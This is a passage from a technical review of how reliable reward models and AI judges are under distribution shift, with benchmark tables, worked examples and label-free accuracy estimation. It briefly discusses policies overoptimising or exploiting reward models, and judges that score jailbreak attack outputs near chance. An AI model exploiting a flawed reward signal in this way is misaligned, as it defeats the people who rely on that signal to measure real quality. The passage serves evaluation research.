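| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Human votes from Frick and colleagues | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Fidelity is still ahead on all three benchmarks, but by much less. The other six reward models are closely related, and six data points are too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.81 from one of 0.90. The best-supported finding is that the fidelity score flagged one reward model as dangerous when its accuracy looked normal. This is valuable, but one case is not enough to tell how often the check would work.

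Lai and colleagues got more direct evidence by training Qwen3-14B to judge answers, rewarding it either for every correct verdict or only for correct verdicts with matching reasons. Rewarding the verdict alone raised accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share of correct verdicts with mismatched reasons from 40% to 47%. Checking the reasons as well gave 76.3% accuracy and cut that share to 29%. Policies started at an average of 53.9 over eight tests and reached 59.4 when trained with the verdict-only reward model and 61.7 with the one also trained on reasons. With the 8-billion-parameter versions, the averages were 57.6 and 59.7, although the two reward models' accuracies on HelpSteer3 differed by only 0.2 points.

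The fidelity score depends on Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference reasons and checked the models' reasons against them. A reward model that preferred the right answer for a good reason missing from the reference would lose credit. Unsurprisingly, given its role, Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate of mismatched reasons of all the models tested. A model's written reasons may also differ from what produced its verdict. Ordinary reward models return only a number, so the fidelity check can't be applied to them.

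### Six reward models and personal preferences

*Personalized RewardBench* shows that a correlation from a few models can establish little. Each of its 2,830 pairs contains two answers of similar general quality, only one of which meets a particular user's criteria. No reward model chose correctly in more than 76% of pairs in any of the three subject areas. Most of the tests gave the reward models no information about the user, so for part of the task they could only guess what most people want.

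The team used six reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from a small language model (best-of-N), and also to train that model with PPO. A larger language model then scored the results against the users' criteria. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and these scores was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO, which the paper describes as a strong relation. The correlations for two older personalised benchmarks were all below 0.15.

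The figures don't support that description. With six models, chance is an unlikely explanation only if the rank correlation is about 0.89 or higher. The paper points out that each reward model's accuracy has a margin of error of only about 3 points. Thousands of test pairs make those accuracies more precise, but they don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from comparing only six models.

Most of the disagreement comes from one reward model, InternLM2 1.8B. It came last of the six on the benchmark, at about 54%, but second in both best-of-N and PPO. Without it, the rank correlations rise to 0.70 for best-of-N and 0.90 for PPO. Nothing in the results justifies leaving it out, and a developer who trusted the benchmark would have rejected it.

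PPO also lowered scores in some cases. Training with InternLM2 20B as the reward model reduced the small language model's average score from 0.14 to 0.08, and its scores in two of the three subject areas fell below 0.01. Best-of-16 with the same reward model had raised the average to 0.18. The team trained without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so overoptimisation is a likely explanation. InternLM2 20B's benchmark accuracy was about 66%, only a point below that of a Skywork reward model, and the policy trained with the Skywork model improved to 0.17.

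### Averaging several reward models

If separately trained reward models overrate different answers, combining them should make each mistake less harmful. The usual method is an ensemble, which averages the scores of several models. Suppose three reward models each give a good answer 5 points, but give a bad answer 9, 2 and 1 points. The first model scores the bad answer higher, but the ensemble scores the good answer higher because the bad answer averages 4 points. An ensemble of ten models needs ten times the memory and compute of one.

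In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) averaged the reward models' weights instead of their scores. This produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than one of the originals. They fine-tuned several copies of the same language model on preferences between summaries, varying the order of the data, the training settings and the exact starting point. To keep the weights compatible, they started each copy with a final layer they had already trained, as Kumar and colleagues had recommended for image classifiers. Le and colleagues, whose interpolation failed, had instead mixed a reward model with a pretrained model that could not yet rank answers.

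In tests on summaries by other language models, averaging two reward models changed accuracy by less than a percentage point. Averaging had a much larger effect on training. A policy trained with the average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with the best single model. When a larger reward model scored the policies' quality, the scores of those trained on single models rose and then collapsed. Averaging more models raised the peak and delayed the collapse. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed the collapse further but did not raise the peak, perhaps because the four extra models were less accurate.

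A small gain in accuracy can therefore come with a large gain in robustness to optimisation. The 79.4% figure needs some caution because the same language model labelled the reward models' training data and judged the comparisons. The result shows closer agreement with that model, not necessarily with people. The team also chose which training stage of each policy to compare.

Weight averaging beat a score ensemble in these experiments. The ensemble had only two members because each one adds computation, but a weight average of two models also beat it. Ramé and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model in which each training run learns a given feature with probability $p$. With many runs, the feature's influence on the ensemble's score is proportional to $p$, but in the weight-averaged model it is proportional to $p^2$, because both the network and its final layer must have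 learned to use it. In the ensemble, a feature that 90% of runs learn would have 9 times the influence of one that 10% learn, and in the weight average it would have 81 times the influence.

Features that only a few training runs learn often help a model memorise wrong labels. With a quarter of the training labels flipped, the weight-averaged model fitted fewer of the flipped labels than the ensemble did and was more accurate on new data. This fits the finding by Sanyal and colleagues that memorising label noise can make classifiers fragile under distribution shift.

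Neither method removes a mistake that all the reward models share. If every run learns to favour long summaries, $p$ is 1 and averaging doesn't change that preference. An ensemble has some advantages, because its members can have different architectures and pretraining, and it can lower the reward when they disagree. But reward models trained on the same preferences may agree on the wrong answer, and a policy can then exploit the average as it would a single model.

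## AI judges faced with newer models, new questions and new subjects

The answers an AI judge grades can change even if nobody optimises against the judge. A judge that graded last year's language models well may be less accurate on this year's.

### Judges trained on weaker models' answers

To imitate the passage of time, Singh and colleagues trained judges on answers from weaker, mostly older language models and tested them on answers from stronger, newer ones. They also did the reverse. The questions have known answers and come from MMLU-Pro and DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems. The four weaker models answered 17% to 26% of the mathematics problems correctly, and the five stronger ones answered 42% to 50%.

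Each pair consists of a right and a wrong answer by the same model, so recognising which model wrote them doesn't help a judge. The weak and strong tests use the same questions. The team built judges from three language models and kept each model's own answers out of its judge's data.

GPT-4o wrote several verdicts with explanations for each training pair, and the team compared three ways of training a judge on them. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the judge to imitate explanations that led to the right verdict. Direct preference optimization (DPO) teaches it to prefer those explanations to ones that led to the wrong verdict. The third method combines the two.

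Let $J_{\text{weak}}$ be a judge trained on weak models' answers and $J_{\text{strong}}$ one trained on strong models' answers, and let $A_{\text{weak}}$ and $A_{\text{strong}}$ be accuracy on the two kinds of answers. The main measures are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{FutureProof} &= A_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}}) - A_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{weak}})\\
\text{RefreshAdvantage} &= A_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{strong}}) - A_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}})\\
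\text{BackCompatibility} &= A_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{strong}}) - A_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{weak}})\\
\text{CompatibilityShift} &= A_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{strong}}) - A_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{strong}})
\end{aligned}$$

FutureProof is the change in an old judge's accuracy when it grades new models' answers, and RefreshAdvantage is the gain from retraining it on those answers. BackCompatibility is the change in accuracy on the old answers after retraining. CompatibilityShift compares the retrained judge's accuracy on old and new answers.

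All the accuracies are consistent accuracies, so a judge gets credit for a pair only if it picks the right answer in both orders. Independent guesses would score 25%, and a judge that always chose the first answer would score zero. These are the results in per cent on mathematics questions that the judges had not seen in training:

| Judge | $J_{\text{weak}}$, weak answers | $J_{\text{weak}}$, strong answers | $J_{\text{strong}}$, weak answers | $J_{\text{strong}}$, strong answers |
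|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, SFT | 46.1 | 41.9 | 44.1 | 42.2 |
| Llama 8B, DPO | 39.4 | 33.9 | 39.6 | 40.9 |
| Llama 8B, both | 58.5 | 55.3 | 57.6 | 59.3 |
| Ministral 8B, SFT | 45.9 | 41.9 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Ministral 8B, DPO | 56.4 | 54.9 | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Ministral 8B, both | 56.7 | 53.3 | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Mistral 24B, SFT | 47.5 | 46.6 | 45.9 | 47.7 |
| Mistral 24B, DPO | 68.6 | 65.4 | 66.3 | 69.7 |
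| Mistral 24B, both | 71.4 | 65.2 | 68.5 | 71.1 |
| **Average** | **54.5** | **50.9** | **53.4** | **55.0** |

Every judge trained on weak answers did worse on strong ones, by 3.6 points on average. The same three language models also lost 3.5 points without any judge training, so the drop isn't clear evidence that the judges had adapted too closely to weak answers. Strong models' mistakes may be harder to spot.

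RefreshAdvantage is better evidence that the training data matter, since it compares two judges on the same answers. Retraining on strong answers added 4.1 points on average. The gain was 1.1 points with SFT, 5.2 with DPO and 5.8 with both. Retrained judges did only 1.1 points worse on the weak answers, so a developer who replaced an old judge with a retrained one would usually gain more than they lost. On MMLU-Pro, where the team trained judges from two of the three language models, the pattern was the same but weaker, with an average FutureProof score of −0.9 points and an average RefreshAdvantage of 2.7.

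### New questions and continual training

The team also tested each judge on new answers to questions from its training set, then compared the results with those on unseen questions to isolate the effect of knowing the question. On mathematics, the trained judges scored lower on unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons. The average loss was 2.5 points with SFT, 5.8 with DPO and 6.3 with both. The untrained models lost only 0.3 points on average, so harder questions do not explain the drop. On MMLU-Pro, the trained judges scored lower on unseen questions in all 12 comparisons, by 1 to 5 points.

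Judges trained with SFT usually lost the least accuracy, but that is a poor reason to choose SFT. On unseen mathematics questions, the Mistral judge trained on weak answers scored 47.5% with SFT, 21 points lower than with DPO, even though the DPO judge had lost more accuracy. These losses matter more for designing held-out tests than for choosing a training method. When trained on strong answers with both methods, the Mistral judge scored 81.3% on new answers to familiar questions and 71.1% on new questions. A developer who held out answers but reused the questions would have overestimated this judge's accuracy on new questions by about 10 points.

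Retraining from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Singh and colleagues also took the judges trained on weak answers with DPO and trained them a little further on strong ones. FutureProof improved for all three judges, but it can rise simply because accuracy on weak answers falls. This happened with Ministral, whose FutureProof rose from −1.6 to −0.4 while its accuracy on strong answers stayed at about 55%. On strong answers, the further training raised accuracy by 3.3 points for Llama and 0.7 for Mistral. All three still scored about 4 points below the judges trained on strong answers from the start. These published accuracies do not support the paper's description of the remaining benefit of retraining as close to zero for two of the judges.

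### A close trend among a few related judges

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have plotted ID against OOD accuracy for a large set of judges. A small version of this test is possible with the nine judges trained on weak mathematics answers, using weak answers as the ID data and strong ones as the OOD data. A rough calculation from their published accuracies gives a correlation of 0.99. The fitted line has a slope close to 1, so a judge that was 10 points better on weak answers was also about 10 points better on strong ones. For the six MMLU-Pro judges trained on weak answers, the correlation is above 0.99.

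This is much closer to the image-classifier trends than anything found so far for reward models, but the shift is mild because both tests use the same questions and the same rule for a correct answer, and only the writers of the answers differ. The judges also come from three language models, and their accuracy varies widely, from 39% to 71%. The trend line is still too imprecise to separate the best judges. The Mistral judge trained with both methods led the one trained with DPO by 2.9 points on weak answers but tied with it on strong answers.

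The judges trained on strong answers are all above this line, by 5 points on average. Strong answers are in-distribution for these judges, so the gap is not evidence of general robustness. Shi and colleagues found the same effect when they compared image classifiers trained on different datasets.

### Fine-tuned and prompted judges on the same benchmarks

Training Mistral as a judge raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics questions from 40.8% to as much as 71.4%, but the questions were of the kind it had trained on. Testing whether fine-tuned judges keep their advantage elsewhere requires comparing them with prompted models on data that neither group was trained on. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this by comparing twelve existing judges on four benchmarks. One is JudgeBench, which has 620 difficult pairs about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Another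 uses the human votes collected by Frick and colleagues. Some of those votes were probably ties, which would explain why every judge scores below 50% on that benchmark.

| Judge | Type | JudgeBench | RewardBench | *RM-Bench* | Human votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | Prompted | 67.1% | 89.9% | 85.2% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Prompted | 63.1% | 84.5% | 73.6% | 41.7% |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | Fine-tuned | 65.8% | 90.5% | 74.5% | 40.5% |
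| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | Fine-tuned | 63.1% | 90.5% | 74.6% | 41.7% |
| Think-J 32B | Fine-tuned | 63.7% | 90.5% | 79.8% | 40.2% |
| JudgeLRM 3B | Fine-tuned | 60.0% | 64.1% | 58.6% | 36.0% |

The two fine-tuned judges with 70 billion parameters beat Llama 3.3 70B by 6 points on RewardBench, the oldest of these benchmarks. On the other three, they range from 1.2 points behind it to 2.8 points ahead. DeepSeek-R1 70B, which wasn't trained specifically as a judge, beats all the existing fine-tuned judges on every benchmark except RewardBench. The judges differ in more than their fine-tuning, so the table can't isolate its effect on any one of them. But a developer who compared the two types on RewardBench alone would have overrated the fine-tuned judges.

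Fine-tuning can produce a judge that generalizes. Qian and colleagues had several language models discuss pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, kept about 8,500 discussions that ended in the right verdict, and trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 to write such discussions by itself. After further reinforcement learning, it beat all twelve of the existing judges it was compared with on all four benchmarks. Training it on another 200 to 500 labelled pairs from data related to each benchmark raised its scores by 1.1 to 3.5 points.

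Across the twelve existing judges, the correlations between scores on pairs of benchmarks range from 0.58 to 0.83, by a rough calculation from the published scores. These correlations are very unstable with so few judges. Leaving out JudgeLRM 3B raises the correlation between JudgeBench and RewardBench from 0.58 to 0.78 and lowers the one between RewardBench and RM-Bench from 0.79 to 0.62. The correlations also can't be used to compute effective robustness because, as with the reward-model benchmarks, neither score in a pair is an ID accuracy.

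### Accuracy by subject and by instruction

A prompted judge's accuracy can also vary widely by subject, which an average score doesn't show. *SLMJury* (2026) tested 16 judges that had no judge-specific training on eight benchmarks in three domains. The best, Phi-4 with 14 billion parameters, agreed with the correct verdicts almost 90% of the time. But the gap between accuracy on mathematics and on general questions ranged from under 10% in some model families to nearly 40% in others. A user who had validated a judge only on mathematics would not know how much its accuracy differed on general questions.

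The same can happen with categories inside one benchmark. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompted judge on 485 pairs from RewardBench 2. The judge met the paper's minimum standard for overall accuracy, but on the pairs about following precise instructions, it chose the better answer only 58 times out of 154 when told to judge strictly. Ties counted as failures, so this is not necessarily worse than guessing, but the judge would be of little use for that category.

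A judge's accuracy also depends on how its instructions are worded. In an earlier experiment on 102 pairs, Usami and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 32B either a neutral instruction or a strict one. It chose the better answer in 82% of pairs with the neutral instruction and 59% with the strict one. Validation results for a prompted judge therefore apply only to the prompt that was tested.

Fine-tuning may at least make verdicts steadier across subjects. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared M-Prometheus 3B, a fine-tuned judge, with its base model. The fine-tuned judge scored 45% to 67% lower on an index of unstable verdicts in each of five categories, including factuality, mathematics and safety. The index doesn't measure accuracy, so the steadier verdicts may still be wrong.

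### Predicting which judge to trust

If no judge is best everywhere, a system could choose judges separately for each answer. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system, Jury-on-Demand, built from ten prompted language models. For each judge, the researchers trained a small classifier to predict whether its score would be close to a human expert's. The classifier uses features of the text, such as length, readability and topic. For each new answer, the system picks the judges with the highest predicted reliability and averages their scores, weighting each score by the judge's predicted reliability.

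Suppose three judges give a summary 5, 4 and 2 points, and their predicted reliabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. A jury of two leaves out the third judge and gives $(0.9\times5 + 0.6\times4)/1.5 = 4.6$ points. A plain average of all three would give 3.7.

The team tested the system on summaries and on answers based on retrieved documents. Its scores for whether those answers were supported by their documents had a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.68 with the human scores, compared with 0.63 for the best single judge and 0.58 for the average of all ten. The classifiers had learned real differences between judges. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as stronger judges on short answers but much worse on long ones, and the system rarely chose it for long answers.

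In these tests, every data source also supplied training examples. The team then left one source out of training at a time:

| Task | Source left out | Jury-on-Demand | Average of all judges | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of answers | ALCE | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Relevance of answers | HotpotQA | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Relevance of answers | MS MARCO | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
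| Accuracy of summaries | DialSummEval | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy of summaries | SummEval | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy of summaries | TL;DR | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Accuracy of summaries | UniSumEval | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Jury-on-Demand beat the plain average on six of the seven sources and lost on SummEval. The plain average is easy to beat because it includes several judges that did very badly. Jury-on-Demand's lead over the best single judge is at most 0.03, which is within the variation that Li and colleagues saw between repeated runs on individual datasets. However, the best single judge differed between sources, and a user without human scores could not have known which to pick. The SummEval result shows the risk of relying on the classifiers. They are trained on one set of texts and used on another, so their accuracy can drop just as a judge's can.

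### Good agreement across questions, poor choices within them

A judge's validation score can also mislead when the data are familiar but the task is different. Users often validate a judge by correlating its scores with human scores over many questions, then use it to pick the best of several answers to one question. In this invented example, the two tasks give opposite results.

| Question | Answer | Human score | Judge's score |
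|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 9 | 8 |
| Easy | B | 8 | 9 |
| Medium | A | 6 | 5 |
| Medium | B | 5 | 6 |
| Hard | A | 3 | 2 |
| Hard | B | 2 | 3 |

The judge picks the worse answer to every question. The two sets of scores still have a correlation of 0.92, because the judge gives higher scores to answers to easy questions, and those answers tend to be better.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this effect on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models, and GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. The reference scores came with the dataset and are themselves only stand-ins for true quality. The main measure is recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves:

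$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{Q_{\text{judge}} - Q_{\text{random}}}{Q_{\text{best}} - Q_{\text{random}}}$$

Each $Q$ is the average reference score of the chosen answers. If random choice averages 0.70 and perfect choice 0.80, a judge whose choices average 0.72 has a recovery of 20%.

GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, but at only 0.27 after Landesberg removed the differences between prompts. Recovery was 21%. Differences between prompts made up 81% of the variance in the reference scores, but they don't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 also gave both answers the same score in two thirds of the pairs.

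Five judges scored the answers to a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Correlation, all answers | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The ordinary correlation ranks these five judges in the same order as recovery does. It would therefore have been a good way to choose among them, at least on this sample, but it would have poorly predicted how well the chosen judge would work.

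A judge's score also depends on which answers are in the test. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, GPT-5's correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the original four answers apart. A benchmark that pairs good answers with obviously bad ones can inflate a judge's score in the same way.

Recalibrating the scores without changing their order improved the ordinary correlation by about 23% on average but had almost no effect on recovery. Asking the judge to compare answers directly helped in some cases. On 7,000 pairs, it cut the share of ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%, though 500 of the pairs were very easy. However, in a smaller test with four answers per prompt, GPT-4.1 mini's recovery was 12% when it compared every pair and 26% with ordinary scores. Developers would have to test the exact selection method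 they plan to use.

### Judges that grade attacks on safety training

Safety researchers use AI judges to decide whether an attack made a language model produce harmful text. Some attacks distort the model's output or generate thousands of attempts, so the text can differ a lot from the examples used to validate the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four safety judges on outputs from four language models under five kinds of attack. The attacks used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and people labelled 6,642 of the outputs.

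On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the judges did little better than guessing. When the models received undisguised requests, for example, the HarmBench judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs and 58% of Gemma 27B's. Changing the threshold for calling an output harmful would not have helped much. JailJudge gave a random harmful output from Llama a higher score than a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

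These figures cover only outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already called harmful, a filter the team used to save labelling effort. By the published counts, people agreed with StrongREJECT in only 22% of these cases. The filter removed nearly all the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. If 900 of 1,000 outputs were plain refusals and a judge got 98% of those and half of the rest right, its overall accuracy would be 93%. A judge can therefore have high accuracy in ordinary validation and near-chance accuracy in this study.

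The difficult outputs still matter most for measuring attacks, because researchers often count an attack as successful if the judge flags even one attempt. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000, an attack that produces 1,000 independent harmless outputs has a 63% chance of being counted as a success. In one of the study's comparisons, an attack that samples many attempts had the highest success rate before correcting for false alarms and the lowest after. Best-of-N selection can make rare mistakes common in the same way.

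The team also released a subset of 41 requests on which average judge accuracy was 70%, compared with 57% on all requests. They chose these requests because the judges were accurate on them, so the 70% is probably too optimistic for new outputs. The subset also doesn't help anyone who needs to measure the harder kinds of harm.

### Mistakes that judges share with the models they grade

A judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models on one leaderboard to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question,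 they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

The team then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The judged accuracy of a model differs from its true accuracy by

$$P(\text{both wrong, same answer}) - P(\text{model right, judge wrong}).$$

In an invented example with 100 questions, a judge answers 80 correctly and a weaker model answers 60 correctly. Both are right on 55, only the model is right on 5, and both are wrong on 15. If they give the same wrong answer on 9 of those 15, the model's judged accuracy is 64%, 4 points above its true accuracy. If they shared only the 5 wrong answers expected by chance, its judged accuracy would be 60%.

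A stronger model might be right on 90 questions, including 13 that the judge gets wrong. Both would be wrong on 7 others and give the same wrong answer on about 4 of those. The model's judged accuracy would be 81%, 9 points too low. The judge would still rank the models correctly, but the gap between them would shrink from 30 points to 17. Kim and colleagues found that real judges also overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. The size of the effect could differ in practice, because a judge that reads the reasoning in an answer might do better than a fixed answer key.

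Choosing a judge from another company reduces shared mistakes only a little. On the first leaderboard, sharing a company raised the rate of shared wrong answers by about 2 points, after allowing for accuracy. Higher accuracy was associated with a larger increase, so the accurate judges that people most want to use also share more mistakes with other good models.

Work from 2026 found that judges share errors with each other as well. In Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21. For $k$ judges with average error correlation $\rho$, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent judges:

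$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

The ten judges were therefore equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39, and nine judges were equivalent to 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 test items, or about 5%, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The safety judges also shared errors. One was right on 54% of the balanced sample but on only 17% of the outputs that all the others got wrong. Because judges share errors, their agreement is limited evidence of their accuracy.

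Using a different kind of judge may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two commercial "decision models", a cheaper and faster type of judge, and found that the two types made many of the same mistakes. Some of these may not be real mistakes, because the judges could have read the grading rules literally where human raters followed unwritten conventions. The data could not show whether the overlap came from this, from shared training, or from disagreement among the raters.

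Kim and colleagues recommend using correct labels to calibrate error rates for every pair of judge and graded model, and Fiedler's biology results also support this. Each new model therefore requires some new labels, even if the judge and the questions stay the same.

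## Estimating accuracy on new data with few or no labels

A developer with a new use for a reward model usually has plenty of prompts and answers but few human judgments of them. If the developer has several models to compare, they can sometimes estimate accuracy well from the unlabelled answers. Otherwise, people have to label some of the new data, and AI judges can reduce that work a little.

### Agreement on the line

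Two classifiers agree on an example when they give the same answer, right or wrong. Measuring how often they agree requires no labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) measured agreement between pairs of neural networks on more than 20 distribution shifts. On shifts where out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy closely followed in-distribution (ID) accuracy on the probit scale, OOD agreement also closely followed ID agreement, with nearly the same slope and intercept. On shifts where the accuracy trend was weak, the agreement trend was weak too.

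The last column of the table gives the average error, in percentage points, of accuracy estimates made from agreement.

| New data | Accuracy: slope, intercept | Agreement: slope, intercept | $R^2$ of agreement | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.84, −0.22 | 0.86, −0.21 | 0.997 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.77, −0.29 | 0.84, −0.23 | 0.996 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.95, −0.31 | 0.97, −0.27 | 0.993 | 2.1 |
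| FMoW satellite images | 0.95, −0.16 | 0.95, −0.12 | 0.995 | 1.3 |
| iWildCam camera traps | 0.70, −0.04 | 0.41, −0.09 | 0.424 | 5.0 |
| Camelyon17 tumours | 0.37, 0.05 | 0.38, 0.08 | 0.226 | 5.5 |

In the first four rows, the agreement line is slightly higher than the accuracy line, so estimates read from the agreement line are a little too high. The gap is largest on CIFAR-10.2, where the agreement line gives 80% for a network with 90% ID accuracy and the accuracy line gives 76%.

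Baek and colleagues could not explain why the lines match. The match usually fails for older methods such as random forests.

### From agreement to an estimate of accuracy

The simpler of their two procedures, ALine-S, has four steps:

1. Measure each model's accuracy on labelled ID data.
2. Measure how often each pair of models agrees on the ID data and on the unlabelled new data.
3. Convert the agreements to the probit scale and fit a line to them.
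4. If the line fits closely, use it to convert each model's ID accuracy into an estimate of its OOD accuracy.

In this invented example, models A, B and C have ID accuracies of 80%, 85% and 90%.

| Pair | ID agreement | OOD agreement | ID, probit | OOD, probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 80% | 67.6% | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| A and C | 84% | 72.4% | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| B and C | 88% | 77.6% | 1.17 | 0.76 |

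The fitted line has a slope of about 0.9 and an intercept of about −0.3. Model C's ID accuracy of 90% is 1.28 on the probit scale, and $0.9 \times 1.28 - 0.3 = 0.85$, which converts back to a predicted accuracy of about 80%. The same steps give about 68% for A and 74% for B.

The second procedure, ALine-D, also uses each model's own agreements on the new data. If $\hat a$ is the fitted slope, it assumes for every pair of models $h$ and $h'$ that

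$$\frac{z_{\text{OOD}}(h)+z_{\text{OOD}}(h')}{2} = g_{\text{OOD}} + \hat a\left(\frac{z_{\text{ID}}(h)+z_{\text{ID}}(h')}{2} - g_{\text{ID}}\right),$$

where $z$ is a model's accuracy and $g$ is the pair's agreement, all on the probit scale. Only the two OOD accuracies are unknown. Three models give three equations, which is enough to solve for three unknowns, and with more models the procedure finds the best overall fit. A model that disagrees with the others unusually often on the new data gets a lower estimate. The errors in the first table come from ALine-D, which did at least as well as ALine-S on all six datasets.

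Fewer than 15 models were often enough. The method also worked with versions of a single network saved during training, with average errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2. A developer with only one model could therefore still try it.

### Fine-tuned foundation models

Baek's networks had mostly trained for many passes over the data, so they had time to become different from one another. Reward models usually start from a pretrained language model and change much less. Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, tested whether models fine-tuned from one pretrained model still differ enough. They varied the random starting weights of the final layer, the order of the training data, or the subset of data each model was trained on.

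The table gives ALine-D's average error as a percentage of the true score, so an estimate of 66% for a model that scores 60% is a 10% error. The CIFAR-10 models are linear classifiers on CLIP features, and the others are small language models. The question-answering models were trained on Wikipedia passages and tested on questions about Amazon reviews or Reddit posts. SNLI tests natural language inference.

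| What varied | Distorted CIFAR-10 images | Amazon questions | Reddit questions | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of the final layer | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Order of the data | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Subset of the data | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

Random starting weights gave the smallest error on all four tasks. With the other two kinds of variation, the models agreed almost as often on new data as on familiar data, although their accuracy had dropped. The choice mattered less when language models wrote out their answers, and all three kinds worked there.

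Models fine-tuned from different language models, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama, also followed a common line. With such a mixed group, the errors were 2% to 3% on SNLI and 2% to 7% on four question-answering shifts. The Llama and Qwen reward models in Le's experiments seemed to follow separate trends on one dataset, so reward models won't necessarily share a common line.

An explicit reward model normally gets a new final layer whose starting weights a developer could easily vary, but prompted judges have no such layer. Saxena and colleagues found weak trends in both accuracy and agreement when they tested checkpoints of the language model OLMo 7B without fine-tuning.

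As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested agreement on the line with preference data, reward models or AI judges. Newer work on predicting accuracy without labels still focuses on images. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that plain agreement ranked models well on two image shifts, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.98, even though the models' confidence was poorly calibrated on both.

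Preference data also differ from most of the successful tests because they allow only two verdicts. Two reward models that both rank a pair wrongly always agree, whereas two models that both misclassify a photograph may choose different wrong classes. The classification tasks on which the method worked in these two papers all had at least three classes. The method failed on the tumour data, which have two classes, but the weak accuracy trend in those data is enough to explain the failure.

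### Failures that agreement can and cannot reveal

The method depends on the accuracy trend, but unlabelled data can often reveal when that trend has broken down. The agreement trends were visibly poor on the tumour and camera-trap images, but the check has to be strict to catch less obvious cases. Saxena and colleagues excluded shifts on which the agreement $R^2$ was 0.95 or lower. Ten of the excluded shifts were image distortions with an $R^2$ between 0.85 and 0.93, which many people would call a good fit, yet ALine's errors on them ranged from 30% to 74%.

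On those ten distortions, a method based on confidence did better, with errors of 13% to 43%. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of ID predictions above it equals the model's ID accuracy, then uses the share of new predictions above the same threshold as the accuracy estimate. This method would probably overestimate the accuracy of LeVine's reward model on translated answers, where the model stayed too confident as its accuracy fell.

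Mistakes that models share are harder to detect. Suppose several reward models have learned to favour long answers. Each is right on 80% of familiar pairs and 60% of new ones, but any two of them agree as often on the new pairs as on the familiar ones. The agreement line then predicts 80% accuracy on the new pairs, and the error can't be detected from the unlabelled data. The same problem can arise with AI judges. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels.

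A change in the labelling rule also can't be detected without new labels. If new annotators prefer refusals where the old ones disliked them, the reward models' verdicts and their agreement with each other stay the same, but their accuracy falls.

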